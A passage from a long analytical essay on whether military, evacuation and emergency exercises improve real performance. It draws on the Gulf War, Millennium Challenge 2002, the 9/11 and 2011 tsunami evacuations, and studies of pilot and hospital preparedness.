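Aircraft destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the area before the ground attack, but less than 24% of the Republican Guard's. At least 600 Iraqi tanks survived and fought back, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

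Iraqi incompetence doesn't fully explain the coalition's one-sided victory in the 1991 Gulf War. The Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks, which revealed their positions and didn't stop shells. At the Battle of 73 Easting, its forward observation posts gave no warning. But other armies have been as badly outclassed without losing so one-sidedly. In the 1967 war, for example, Israel's loss rate against Arab armies was more than ten times the coalition's.

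The scholars Rochlin and Demchak describe critics who thought the fighting resembled a structured training exercise after the first few days. If the critics are right, the enemy seldom did anything unexpected, and the war tested how well Americans could repeat what they had practised.

Biddle's explanation is that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Good weapons let skilled troops exploit enemy mistakes that would once have done limited damage. A tank dug properly into the ground is hard to see or hit even with advanced sights, but one behind a pile of sand is an easy target.

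He supported this with computer simulations of 73 Easting that changed one thing at a time. The American force had 68 vehicles.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, control of the air (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| No warning | Thermal sights, control of the air | 5 |
| Poor positions | Thermal sights, control of the air | About 2 |
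| None | Thermal sights, control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions | Control of the air | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Control of the air | 16 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Neither | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, control of the air, but a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Correcting one Iraqi mistake raised American losses by three vehicles, and correcting the other raised them by almost none. Correcting both raised them by nearly 50, far more than the two effects added together. Because the Americans had thermal sights and control of the air, either mistake alone was enough for the Iraqis to lose the battle.

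Only the last row reduces American skill. In that run the attackers arrive a few at a time, as poorly trained units tend to, and lose more than ten times as many vehicles as in the base case. This is the closest Biddle comes to measuring the effect of training. It assumes that training kept the real formation together, and it depends on a computer model of one battle in an open desert. The simulations are strong evidence that skill and technology interact, but they can't show where the skill came from.

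Biddle concludes that the United States should not cut training to pay for newer weapons. If his model is right, that conclusion follows whether troops learned their skills at Fort Irwin, at Hohenfels or on the firing range at home.

### The National Guard brigades

The war could have provided a comparison between units with different amounts of training. In late 1990 the Army called up three combat brigades of the National Guard, whose members are mostly part-time soldiers. It had planned for these brigades to fight as part of its active divisions and had given them similar equipment. In peacetime reports, the brigades had estimated that they would need at most about six weeks of training.

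Active Army officers who assessed the three brigades thought they needed much longer to train. Georgia's 48th Infantry Brigade trained for about three months, much of it against the opposing force at Fort Irwin. The Army declared it ready on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped. Active brigades went to the Gulf in place of all three.

The Army clearly believed that modern tanks were not enough. No one knows whether it was right about these brigades, because they never fought Iraqi forces. If the 48th had fought the Republican Guard after only six weeks' training, its losses would have been far better evidence about training than anything the war produced.

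### Millennium Challenge 2002

An opposing force is useful only if it can win. In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that had about 13,500 participants and cost around $250 million. It combined computer simulation with real troops to test new ideas about how American forces should fight. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf.

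After the American side sent an ultimatum, Van Riper decided to attack first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid radio interception. He then fired many missiles at the approaching fleet and followed them with attacks by small boats. The simulation counted 16 American ships as sunk, including an aircraft carrier, losses that would have killed thousands of sailors in a real war.

The organisers restored the ships and started again, but restricted what Van Riper could do. By his account, they told him to switch on air-defence radars where the Americans could destroy them, and not to fire at aircraft bringing in troops. He stopped commanding the force before the game ended in an American victory, and his complaints soon reached the press.

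The organisers had a reasonable defence of the restart. Real paratroopers and Marines were available only on certain days, and they would have had nothing to do if the game had ended at the start. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that restoring the fleet gave the military almost two more weeks of experiment. Others said the simulation had placed the ships closer to shore than they would have been in a war and had not represented their defences properly.

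None of this justifies the later restrictions. The command acknowledged in its final report that it had constrained the opposing force until the outcome was scripted, which ensured an American victory. A scripted landing can show whether radios work and paratroopers arrive on time, but not whether the plan would defeat an enemy. The organisers would have learned more by recording the first defeat as a result, changing the American plan and letting Van Riper attack it again.

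### What an opponent adds to a script

A scripted exercise can include only the problems its writer thought of. Van Riper found a weakness in the American plan because he was looking for a way to beat it. An opponent therefore partly addresses the problem Clarke identified in emergency plans, since a player who wants to win has no reason to respect the plan's assumptions. An opponent also makes players face the consequences of their decisions. At Fort Irwin, a commander who neglected his scouts did not have to wait for an evaluator's opinion, because the opposing force attacked from the direction he had failed to watch.

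Realistic training has drawbacks. Pilots who practise hard manoeuvres crash more often, and the Air Force had restricted its training for that reason. An opposing force can also prepare troops for the wrong enemy. Fort Irwin's imitation Soviet regiment had been good preparation for the Republican Guard, which used Soviet equipment and fought in a desert. But in 2003 an American general in Iraq said that the enemy his troops faced, irregular fighters, was "different from the one we'd war-gamed against".

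No combat record isolates the effect of the opponent from the rest of the training. Pilots at Top Gun also got better instructors, more flying and frank debriefings, any of which might have helped without aircraft that imitated MiGs. To isolate the opponent's effect, the Army could randomly assign battalions to two kinds of rotation with the same number of days, observers and reviews. One group would fight an opposing force free to choose its own actions, and the other would fight one that followed a script. Both would then face an opponent that neither had met and that used different tactics. This test would still be an exercise rather than combat, but it would show whether fighting a free opponent prepares battalions better for an unfamiliar one.

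## Whether evacuation drills save lives: the World Trade Center and the 2011 tsunami

Most people's only experience of a rehearsal exercise is an evacuation drill, in which the alarm usually sounds on an announced day and everyone walks to the same place. Many people caught in the attacks on the World Trade Center and the 2011 tsunami in Japan had done such drills, some only days before.

### The towers after 1993

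On 26 February 1993 a bomb exploded in a car park beneath the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. It disabled the emergency communication system, so nobody could tell the people upstairs what to do. Smoke rose through the stairwells, and the emergency lights there lost power within about 75 minutes. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) reports that people on the upper floors took between one and a half and three hours to get out, and that the last offices emptied after about four hours. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) describes a slower evacuation, in which firefighters found workers at their desks six hours after the order to leave.

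The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran the towers, spent about $250 million on repairs and safety improvements. It put luminous paint on the handrails and stairs, gave the stairwell lights several sources of power, and built command posts in the lobbies. It also gave torches, whistles and special training to the fire wardens, office workers responsible for getting everyone off their floor.

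Each floor of the World Trade Center was supposed to hold a drill every six months, with three days' notice to occupants. When the alarm sounded, they gathered in the corridor outside a stairwell, where wardens gave them a number to call and told them not to use the lifts and to obey the building's fire safety staff. If there was a real fire, they were to walk down to three floors below it and wait there.

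World Trade Center drills prepared people for an ordinary fire on one floor, and they usually ended in the corridor. A 1973 New York law barred employers and building managers from making anyone enter the stairs. Full evacuations were also rare in real emergencies. *Factors associated with high-rise evacuation* (2007) explains that standard procedures move only some of the occupants because tall buildings have sprinklers and other protection that should contain a fire.

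### What survivors had practised

At 8.46 am on 11 September 2001, hijackers flew an airliner into the North Tower, destroying every stairwell from the 92nd floor up. A second aircraft hit the South Tower at 9.03, damaging floors from the 78th up. The South Tower collapsed at 9.59 and the North Tower at 10.28.

For the federal investigation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Averill and colleagues telephoned 803 survivors chosen at random from the list of people with security badges, and held more than 200 interviews in person. About two years after the attack, Gershon and colleagues at Columbia University surveyed 1,444 people who had left the towers, many of whom had volunteered to take part.

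| | NIST investigation | Columbia study |
|---|---|---|
| Had taken part in a drill | 66% in the previous year | 80% at some time |
| Had entered a stairwell during a drill | 17% of those who had drilled in the previous year | 10% |
| Average delay before leaving | About 4 to 7 minutes, depending on tower and floor | 6 minutes |
| Average time to get out, North Tower | 42 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Average time to get out, South Tower | 25 minutes | 22 minutes |

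The drills did not teach people much about the building. In the NIST survey, 93% of those who had drilled said somebody had told them where the nearest stairwell was, but about half of all respondents had never used a stairwell in the towers before September 11. Only 42% of the Columbia sample knew that each tower had three stairwells. About a quarter thought they could escape by the roof, and another quarter were unsure. Locked doors blocked the way to the roof, and the training had not included explicit instructions to avoid going up.

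In the NIST survey, around two-thirds of survivors with fire drill training called it somewhat or very helpful, but 60% of survivors in the Columbia sample said their fire safety training had not prepared them to evacuate.

### Why so many people got out

About 17,400 people were in the towers when the first aircraft struck, and more than 2,100 of them died. Most of the dead were on or above the floors the aircraft hit. NIST estimated that about 7,500 people below the 92nd floor of the North Tower survived and 107 died, a survival rate of more than 98%. In the South Tower, only 11 of the dead had been below the 78th floor when the attack began.

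Almost everyone on those lower floors survived, so a drill can't have made much difference to who lived. It might have helped people leave faster. Averill and colleagues tested what delayed people's departure, but did not include drills in their model. They found that damage and smoke, the height of the floor, looking for information and preparing to leave mattered most.

Gershon and colleagues came closer to testing drills. They scored each person's knowledge of the building and experience of emergencies, including drills, and found no link between the score and how soon people left or how long they took. They also scored how seriously employers treated emergencies, for example whether managers joined drills and whether there was a written plan. Compared with people whose scores on this second scale were very low, people with high scores had 3.25 times the odds of leaving promptly in the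 North Tower and 2.36 times the odds in the South Tower. These estimates are very imprecise, and the first could be as low as 1.08. A company that takes drills seriously may also have managers who tell people to leave, so the drills themselves might not be the cause.

Experience of the 1993 bombing may also explain the prompt departures. In the NIST survey, 16% of respondents had been there during the bombing. One survivor felt the building sway and heard a colleague say, "They did it again." The Columbia knowledge score counted a previous evacuation alongside drills, so it cannot separate their effects.

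The low number of occupants probably mattered most. Each tower was less than half full because it was early, some parents were taking children to the first day of school, and the public observation deck had not opened. In computer simulations, 8,800 people needed 52 to 71 minutes to leave one undamaged tower, and 19,800 people needed at least 92 minutes. NIST estimated that if each tower had held 19,800 people, about 14,000 people in total would not have got out.

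There is better evidence that the changes to the stairwells helped than that the drills did. Survivors named the luminous markings and assistance from colleagues and emergency workers among the things that helped them most. The 2001 evacuation was much faster than the one in 1993, but in 1993 the stairs were dark and full of smoke, and more people were using them.

### The instruction to go back

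People in the South Tower had 16 minutes to leave before the second aircraft hit. At about 9.00 an announcement said that the fire was in the other tower, their building was safe, and they should return to their offices. Two minutes later another announcement said they could leave if conditions on their floor warranted it.

The drills had taught people to obey the building's fire safety staff, and obeying them this time was dangerous. One survivor left the stairs, took a lift back to an office on a floor in the 30s, and was on the telephone when the aircraft struck. On a floor in the 60s, a fire warden told colleagues to ignore the announcement and leave.

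Most people did not wait for instructions. More than 90% of the South Tower's survivors had started to leave before the second impact, and about three-quarters of the people above the 78th floor had got below the floors it damaged. In the Columbia study, people in the South Tower who had heard an announcement had about 1.5 times the odds of being slow to start leaving. The true effect may have been larger, because neither survey could include people who returned to the upper floors and died.

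The best-known story about drills and the 11 September attacks concerns the bank Morgan Stanley, which had about 2,700 staff in the South Tower. Colleagues say that Rick Rescorla, its head of security, had made them practise walking down the stairs two abreast every few months since the 1993 bombing. On the day of the attacks, he ignored the advice to stay in the building and sent everyone down. Nearly all of them survived, but Rescorla died after going back to look for stragglers.

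Rescorla's drills included a part that most others left out. They probably helped staff leave sooner and distrust the announcement, and may have kept the stairs moving for people from higher floors. But all of Morgan Stanley's offices were below the 78th floor, where almost everybody survived regardless of employer. Nobody has compared how quickly its staff and their neighbours left, so the story doesn't show that the drills saved 2,700 lives.

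### Hazard maps on the Japanese coast

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused the tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The disaster left about 18,500 people dead or missing, and most of them drowned. On much of the coast, the wave arrived at least half an hour after the earthquake.

Towns there had held tsunami drills for decades, and their governments had published hazard maps showing which streets a tsunami would flood. To draw these maps, experts choose an earthquake, calculate the wave it would cause, and mark how far the water would reach. In this region they had generally chosen past earthquakes or an expected one of around magnitude 8. The 2011 earthquake released about 30 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.

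Flood maps look more certain than the assumptions behind them, so families living just outside the predicted flood zone could reasonably conclude that they did not need to run. In Iwate prefecture, the first official warning made this worse because it predicted a wave of only 3 metres, and many people lost power before they could hear the higher figures that followed.

### Kamaishi

Toshitaka Katada, a civil engineer at Gunma University, had worked with schools in Kamaishi, a city in Iwate, for several years before the tsunami. He taught three principles:

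- Do not trust the hazard map. Katada had pupils find their homes and schools on it, then explained that the next tsunami might be bigger than the one its authors had assumed.
- Do your utmost. On reaching a safe place, pupils should go on to a safer one if they have time.
- Lead others. People tend to wait until somebody else moves, so a pupil who runs first gives everyone else a reason to follow.

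Kamaishi East Junior High School and Unosumai Elementary School stood next to each other near the sea, outside the mapped flood zone. After the earthquake, the junior high school's loudspeakers had no power, and its pupils began to run without waiting for an announcement. Staff at the elementary school had been moving children to the third floor, but when they saw the older pupils running, they took the children outside and followed.

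About 600 children reached the designated refuge, a care home roughly 800 metres away. A cliff behind it had started to crumble, and a local resident warned that this was not normal. The group moved to another care home on higher ground, with older pupils helping the younger ones, and climbed further when they saw the wave. Water covered both schools and reached the first refuge soon after they left.

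Five of the nearly 3,000 elementary and junior high school pupils in Kamaishi died, none of them while in their teachers' care. More than 1,000 other people in the city died or went missing.

### Refuges that flooded

In the same district of Kamaishi, many residents went to the Unosumai disaster prevention centre, a two-storey building close to sea level. The city had planned it as a shelter for use after a disaster. The official tsunami refuge was on higher ground, but the city had let residents use the centre for drills because more people would attend if they did not have to climb. Residents had practised going there on 3 March, eight days before the tsunami. The city later estimated that about 160 people died in the building.

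The same thing happened in Rikuzentakata, further south, where the tsunami flooded more than half of the city's designated refuges. The city estimated that at least 300 people died in them. About 80 people had gone to the municipal gymnasium, and only a few survived.

Drills probably made the deaths at the Unosumai centre more likely. Someone with no habit of going there might have stayed at home and died, but might also have followed a neighbour uphill.

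### Okawa Elementary School

Okawa Elementary School stood beside a large river in the city of Ishinomaki, about four kilometres from the sea. The hazard map predicted that a tsunami would not reach the school, and the city had named it as a refuge for local residents. The school's emergency manual told staff to take pupils to "vacant land or a park" in a tsunami, but did not name a specific place.

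After the earthquake, teachers gathered the children in the playground and kept them there for about 45 minutes while they and local residents discussed where to go. Pupils had climbed the hill behind the school in lessons. Survivors and parents say that some children asked to go up it, while adults worried about falling trees and landslides. The group set out for a slightly higher spot near the bridge, towards the river, and the wave reached them within minutes. Of the 78 children who were still there, 74 died, along with ten of the 11 teachers.

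Families of 23 of the children sued. In 2018 the Sendai High Court ruled that the school and the city should have prepared a proper evacuation plan before the earthquake. The map showed the school outside the flood zone, but the court held that this did not excuse them, because staff should have checked the map against what they knew of the site, including the river. Japan's Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 2019.

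### How much Katada's teaching explains

Comparing Kamaishi with Okawa makes Katada's teaching look more effective than the evidence supports. Richard Lloyd Parry, a journalist who wrote a book about Okawa, counted 75 children across Japan who died that day in their teachers' care, 74 of them at Okawa. Like Kamaishi's schools, hundreds of others got their pupils to safety, most of them without Katada's help.

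The better evidence for Katada comes from children who were not at school. Most pupils of Kamaishi Elementary School, in the city centre, had gone home early that day. All 184 pupils survived, and some said they had persuaded parents or grandparents to leave with them. Those at home had no teacher to follow, so what they had learned is a likely explanation for their survival. Elsewhere on the coast, several hundred schoolchildren died, mostly after leaving school or while with their families. But nobody has compared Kamaishi's children with children from equally dangerous streets in other towns.

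### A route or a rule

A route is quick to follow, but the teachers at Okawa did not have one. If they had practised walking up the hill each year, they would probably have gone straight there, and the children would have lived even if no one had questioned the hazard map. The people who went to the Unosumai centre followed a route to the wrong place. Kamaishi's pupils had learned a route and a rule for when to abandon it.

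A drill should therefore teach both the route and the rule. Knowing the route gets people moving before they have worked out what is happening, and knowing the rule helps them decide what to do if the route fails. Katada's rule suits a tsunami because people can apply it by looking around for higher ground, and because a pupil who climbs farther than necessary loses only a few hours.

An evacuation rule is harder to write for a skyscraper than for a tsunami. If everyone leaves whenever an alarm sounds, they fill the stairs that firefighters need, often for a fire that the sprinklers would have put out. A more sensible rule would be to leave without waiting for permission after feeling the building move or seeing serious damage, and to try another stairwell if one is blocked.

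People can follow that rule only if they know where the other stairwells are. After the second aircraft struck, one of the South Tower's three stairwells was still passable, and at least 18 people used it to get down past the damaged floors. Nobody knows how many others could have reached it, but fewer than half of the Columbia sample knew how many stairwells there were.

No study has compared people who practised a fixed route with people who also learned a rule for leaving it. Researchers could run one cheaply in a large New York office building, where drills have been allowed to use the stairs since the 2000s. People on some floors would use their nearest stairwell in every drill, while people on other floors would sometimes find a warden blocking it. In a later drill, the researchers would block a stairwell on every floor without warning, and record how many people found another one without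 being told and how long they took.

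## Whether to rehearse one scenario or general capabilities

People in a coastal town know roughly what a tsunami does, even if they don't know how high the next one will reach. Most organisations know less about their next emergency but still have to decide what to practise. All-hazards planners want them to rehearse the functions needed in every emergency. Scenario planners want them to work through particular threats in detail, because they think general exercises leave out the hard decisions.

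In any emergency, a water company has to call in staff, settle who is in charge, warn customers and inform the health authorities, and an all-hazards exercise would practise all four. But what the warning should say depends on the cause. If sewage has entered the supply, customers should boil their water. If fertiliser has washed into the reservoir, they should not, because boiling evaporates some of the water and leaves the nitrate more concentrated. A company that had only practised sending warnings quickly might give customers the wrong advice.

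### The case for general capabilities

According to *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000* (2025), Enrico Quarantelli and others criticised planners in the early 1990s for sorting disasters by cause and urged them to focus on the social and institutional consequences. A flood and a chemical leak can both leave thousands of people needing shelter and news of their relatives.

The best argument for rehearsing general capabilities is that organisations are bad at predicting which emergency they will face. Britain planned mainly for influenza and then had to deal with a coronavirus. Practice in calling in staff and sharing information would have been useful in either case.

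The best evidence comes from Israel, where the health ministry tells hospitals to apply the same principles to bombings, chemical incidents and disease outbreaks, and to change only what is specific to each. Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, scored 24 hospitals on 490 measures, of which 239 applied to all three. These shared measures made up 69% to 78% of the measures for each kind of emergency, which supports the claim that responses to different emergencies have most of their functions in common.

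Hospitals that were better prepared for one kind of emergency tended to be better prepared for the other two, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.55. A hospital's training and drill score for one kind also correlated with its overall preparedness for the other two (0.44 to 0.57).

Adini and colleagues do not claim that preparing for one emergency made hospitals better prepared for another. A hospital with money and an energetic emergency planner would probably score well on everything. The shared measures may also count towards all three scores, which would make them rise and fall together even if the specific preparations were unrelated. The inspectors graded plans, drills, knowledge and equipment rather than the response to a real event.

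### The case for detailed scenarios

A scenario planner could still point to the remaining quarter or so of the measures, which include decontamination teams and isolation rooms that a hospital cannot improvise. In the Israeli study, hospitals better equipped for chemical incidents were better prepared for them (a correlation of 0.75), but not for bombings or outbreaks.

Scenario planners argue that the details of a scenario determine which decisions people rehearse. British commanders discovered that they meant different things by "clear" only because their scenario included a gunman. Ministers in Exercise Cygnus never had to decide whether to contain the virus, because the exercise started in the seventh week of the outbreak. A general exercise in command and communication would have raised neither the confusion over "clear" nor the question of containment.

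The American officials who wrote a set of national scenarios after the attacks of 2001 broadly favored rehearsing specific scenarios. Nuclear regulators also require each plant to rehearse nuclear plant accidents rather than emergencies in general. The obvious weakness of this approach is that a scenario becomes less likely to match the real event as its writers add detail.

The two sides disagree most about whether judgement practised in one emergency helps in a different one. If it does, the water company could rehearse almost any difficult scenario. Otherwise, it has to rehearse the emergency it will face, which it cannot know in advance.

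### American planning since the 1960s

FEMA's guide to emergency planning is partly derived from a 1960s civil defence guide, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FEMA Releases All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning Guide* (2009). After the 2001 attacks, federal officials emphasized specific threats more, and a presidential directive of December 2003 called for a set of planning scenarios. Several states then mistakenly posted the confidential document outlining them on their websites, according to Associated Press' *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005).

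Twelve of the 15 National Planning Scenarios were terrorist attacks, according to Ding in *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition*. The attacks included a small nuclear bomb, anthrax, plague and an exploding chlorine tank. The other three scenarios were pandemic influenza, an earthquake and a hurricane.

According to a government leaflet, *Emergency Planning*, the aim was to find the smallest number of credible scenarios that would establish the range of things responders had to be able to do. Officials did not intend the scenarios as predictions. The *National Planning Scenarios* generally names no location, so that any city could scale the numbers to its own population. A chart from February 2005, *HSPD-8*, shows that planners then listed the tasks the scenarios might require, followed by the capabilities that federal, state and local bodies should maintain. Federal officials were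 therefore using scenarios to work out which general capabilities the country needed. Because 12 of the 15 scenarios were attacks, the result was likely to favour capabilities for dealing with terrorism.

President Barack Obama replaced the directive in 2011. The National Preparedness Goal that followed listed 31 core capabilities (32 since 2015), such as mass care and public warning, and left communities to assess their own threats. The current edition of FEMA's guide, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), describes a base plan with annexes, while separate FEMA guides cover particular functions and hazards. Some exercise planning now starts without a threat. The State of Oregon's *IPPW Situation Manual Template* is for a workshop in which local officials schedule a year of exercises around the capabilities they want to improve, and it states that the workshop uses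 no scenario.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a review of national preparedness policies. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) gave officials 240 days, until mid-November, to recommend how to "move away from an all-hazards approach". The National Association of Counties' *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness* describes the intended replacement as investment and preparedness based on risk. Advice to local governments has changed little so far. In July 2026 ICMA (2026), an association of city and county managers, was still recommending FEMA's guide.

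The World Health Organization (WHO) also recommends the all-hazards approach, but has moved towards a compromise for pandemics. Since 2023 its programme on emerging threats has grouped diseases by how they spread, starting with those that infect people through the airways. A health ministry can rehearse decisions about masks, schools and borders for an unnamed respiratory virus without assuming that it will be influenza.

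### Pilots and surprise

A study published in 2013 tested whether pilots could use a practised response when an emergency looked different from the one they had rehearsed. The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies that airlines rehearse regularly, including an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

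The same pilots flew both versions, so differences in ability cannot explain the result. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) similarly found that airline pilots surprised by a stall had more difficulty following the recovery procedure than pilots who expected one. Neither study tested whether better training would have helped, and Annemarie Landman told PsyPost (2018) that it was still not very clear how to train pilots for surprise.

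Her group then published an experiment on that question in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type few of them knew well. They flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in all, in which an engine or the rudder failed. The researchers randomly assigned the pilots to two groups of ten, with a few adjustments to balance experience.

Pilots in the predictable group knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated the same failure several times in a row. Pilots in the varied group knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures came at different moments, on different sides and in different winds, with the types mixed together, and the researchers explained each failure only after the pilots had experienced it.

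Both groups then faced a test at an airport they had not used in practice. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. A slow aircraft with one weak engine rolls towards that engine if the pilot uses too much power on the other, so the pilot has to land with little power or keep the speed up.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
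| Power in the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Part of the final stage in which pilots set the engines unevenly to keep control | 46% | 18% |
| Ease of understanding the failures, rated by the pilots (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group responded to the roll by adding power, which made the roll worse. A gap of nine landings to two would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.002).

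The researchers also included a surprise unrelated to the practice, a speed indicator that gradually read too low. The two groups did about equally well, which is some evidence that they were comparable. Varied practice helped pilots with a new form of the problem they had studied, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

The experiment was small and the practice was brief. Because the test came straight afterwards, the results do not show how long the advantage lasts. The same research group has since studied other aspects of stall training, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with more pilots. Newer work has concentrated on pilots' startle and surprise reactions. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) links stronger startle in a simulator to slower handling of information.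 This helps to explain why surprised pilots make mistakes, but the study did not test a remedy.

### Recognition and execution

To deal with an emergency, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. In an announced drill, the instructor has already done the first three. Repeating the drill makes the last step fast and accurate, which matters when there are only seconds to act, but it gives no practice in recognising the problem. "People don't just have these recognition skills," Geven said. "They need to be learned."

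When the wind, the timing and the failed side change from run to run, pilots learn to look for the features that stay the same, which are the ones that matter. Mixing different failures also keeps them from assuming that the last answer will work again. The group that trained with varied failures took longer to identify them during training, so an instructor comparing the two methods at the end of the session might have preferred the predictable one.

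The 2018 results complicate this explanation slightly. In the final test, the varied group did not name the failures significantly sooner than the other group, but they better understood how power, speed and control affected one another and were better at acting on that understanding.

Real accidents have happened because people failed to recognise the problem they faced. In June 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 did not adequately recognise that their speed readings were unreliable and that the aircraft had stalled, according to Cranfield University's *How do pilots prepare for complex flight safety events?* The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

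Repeating one scenario can also ingrain the wrong response. Pilots used to prepare for flying tests by practising a scripted stall recovery, and the tests rewarded them for using full power and trying not to lose height. FAA (2022), a publication from the American aviation regulator, explains that this technique can dangerously prolong a stall, and that pilots usually have enough height to recover properly.

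### Ten exercise days

The water company can afford ten exercise days a year. Its managers list eight things that could make the water unsafe or cut it off, including sewage, fertiliser, a cyberattack and a long power cut. They think the eight are equally likely, and that there is a 40% chance the next crisis will come from something not on the list.

In a day spent on common functions, staff can practise calling people in, taking command, warning customers and informing health officials four times each, and correct their mistakes between rounds. If they spend the day on one scenario instead, they work through it in depth but use each function once.

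| Common-functions days | Scenario days | Practices of each function | Listed events covered | Chance that the real event is one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| 7 | 3 | 31 | 3 of 8 | 23% |
| 4 | 6 | 22 | 6 of 8 | 45% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 of 8 | 60% |

After ten common-functions days, staff could send any warning quickly, but they would never have had to decide whether to tell people to boil the water or not to drink it. After ten scenario days, they would have considered all eight events, two of them twice, but would have had few chances to redo a clumsy warning.

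Scenario days give staff some practice of the common functions as well as the hard decisions, which common-functions days leave out. Moving from three scenario days to six doubles the chance that staff have rehearsed the real event and still leaves 22 practices of each function. If the company spreads its ten days evenly, staff will use every function about once every five weeks under any of these plans, close to the monthly interval that worked best for resuscitation. Four common-functions days and six scenario days seem sensible. A company with many new staff would want more common-functions days, and one whose staff handle burst pipes every week would need fewer.

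These figures count only events the company has rehearsed. They don't include what rehearsing six scenarios might teach staff about a seventh, which is what the two schools disagree about.

### Exercises for a threat nobody has described

Practice is more likely to carry over if organisers choose scenarios that require opposite actions. If every scenario ended with the company shutting off the water supply, staff would learn to shut it off. At least one scenario should make that the worse choice, perhaps because a hospital and the fire service need the water even if nobody can drink it. American nuclear exercises lacked this variety for years, because most scenarios ended in a large release of radiation.

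Organisers can also write down the decisions in each scenario and look for one that recurs. For the water company, this might be whether to stop the supply before the laboratory confirms that the water is dangerous. Staff who make that decision in six different settings are training much like the varied group of pilots. The company can then settle who has the authority to stop the supply, who takes over if that person is away, and how much evidence is enough, all without knowing the cause. Kamaishi's pupils had a rule of this kind when they abandoned their first refuge.

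Organisers can also keep the scenario secret and change it partway through. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (2023) recommends varied and unexpected simulator scenarios for pilots, largely because of work by Landman's group. Hospital staff interviewed for *Operational enablers and barriers in hospital incident command* (2026) also valued unannounced scenarios and realistic dilemmas, though that study covers one tabletop exercise in one hospital and reports only opinions. Hawaii's false missile alert gives organisers good reason to mark every message as an exercise and keep practice systems separate from real ones.

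Organisers can also remove a person or system that everybody relies on. The water company's operations director might go home at ten in the morning, or the control screens might go blank. Researchers call this perturbation training. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* explains that cutting a communication link without warning forces the whole team to find new ways of coordinating. Jamie Gorman and colleagues tested the idea in 2010 with three-person teams flying a simulated drone. Teams that had trained with such disruptions outperformed the others in two of three unfamiliar missions. An exercise like this would have suited the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where planners had assumed that the batteries would work.

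Teaching people a general technique for coping with surprise looks less promising. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) describes a European course in which pilots learned to relax physically, say aloud what they could see and hear, and then question their assumptions. Nineteen pilots completed it, and it helped them in training. But when the researchers followed up, only a small percentage had used the technique in a real unexpected situation. Other crew members often had not learned it, and it was not part of the airline's standard procedures. Hancock and colleagues found no accepted way to measure resilience, and they cite a warning that people who are resilient in one situation may not be in another.

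### A trial that would settle the dispute

Researchers could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning hospitals, where inspectors already know how to score preparedness, to three programmes with the same number of exercise days. One group would practise only common functions, another would repeatedly rehearse one detailed scenario, and the third would work through contrasting scenarios without knowing them in advance.

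Six months after the last exercise, every hospital would face unannounced simulations of two emergencies that none of them had rehearsed. One should resemble the rehearsed scenarios in its central decision and the other should not, because the pilots' results suggest that varied practice helps only with the first kind. The researchers would need to choose both emergencies after the training had finished, so that nobody could prepare for them. Evaluators who did not know which programme a hospital had followed would record how long it took to alert staff and set up a command team, and whether its leaders made the important decisions correctly.

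A country the size of Israel would have too few hospitals to detect a moderate difference, so several countries would have to take part. With 12 hospitals in each of two groups, nine successes in one and three in the other would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04), but eight and four easily could (p = 0.22).

If hospitals that had practised only common functions made the hard decisions as well as hospitals that had rehearsed contrasting scenarios, all-hazards planners would be right and detailed scenarios would be a waste of money. If rehearsing a scenario helped only in related emergencies, organisations would have to choose scenarios by the decisions they require and accept being unprepared for some emergencies.

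## What makes institutions act on exercise findings: Hurricane Pam, bank war games and stress tests

A well-chosen scenario exposes more faults, but someone still has to fix them. British and American officials did not fix most of the serious gaps exposed by Cygnus and Crimson Contagion. But regulators insist on fixing the faults that exercises expose around American nuclear plants.

Suppose the water company learns in an exercise that its night manager can't close a main valve because a contractor holds the only key. A repair depends on four things. One named person has to be responsible for fixing the fault and explain if it is still there next year. That person needs the authority to demand the key from the contractor and the money to copy it. The repair needs a deadline. Somebody else has to check it, preferably by phoning the night manager at 2 am and asking for the valve to be closed.

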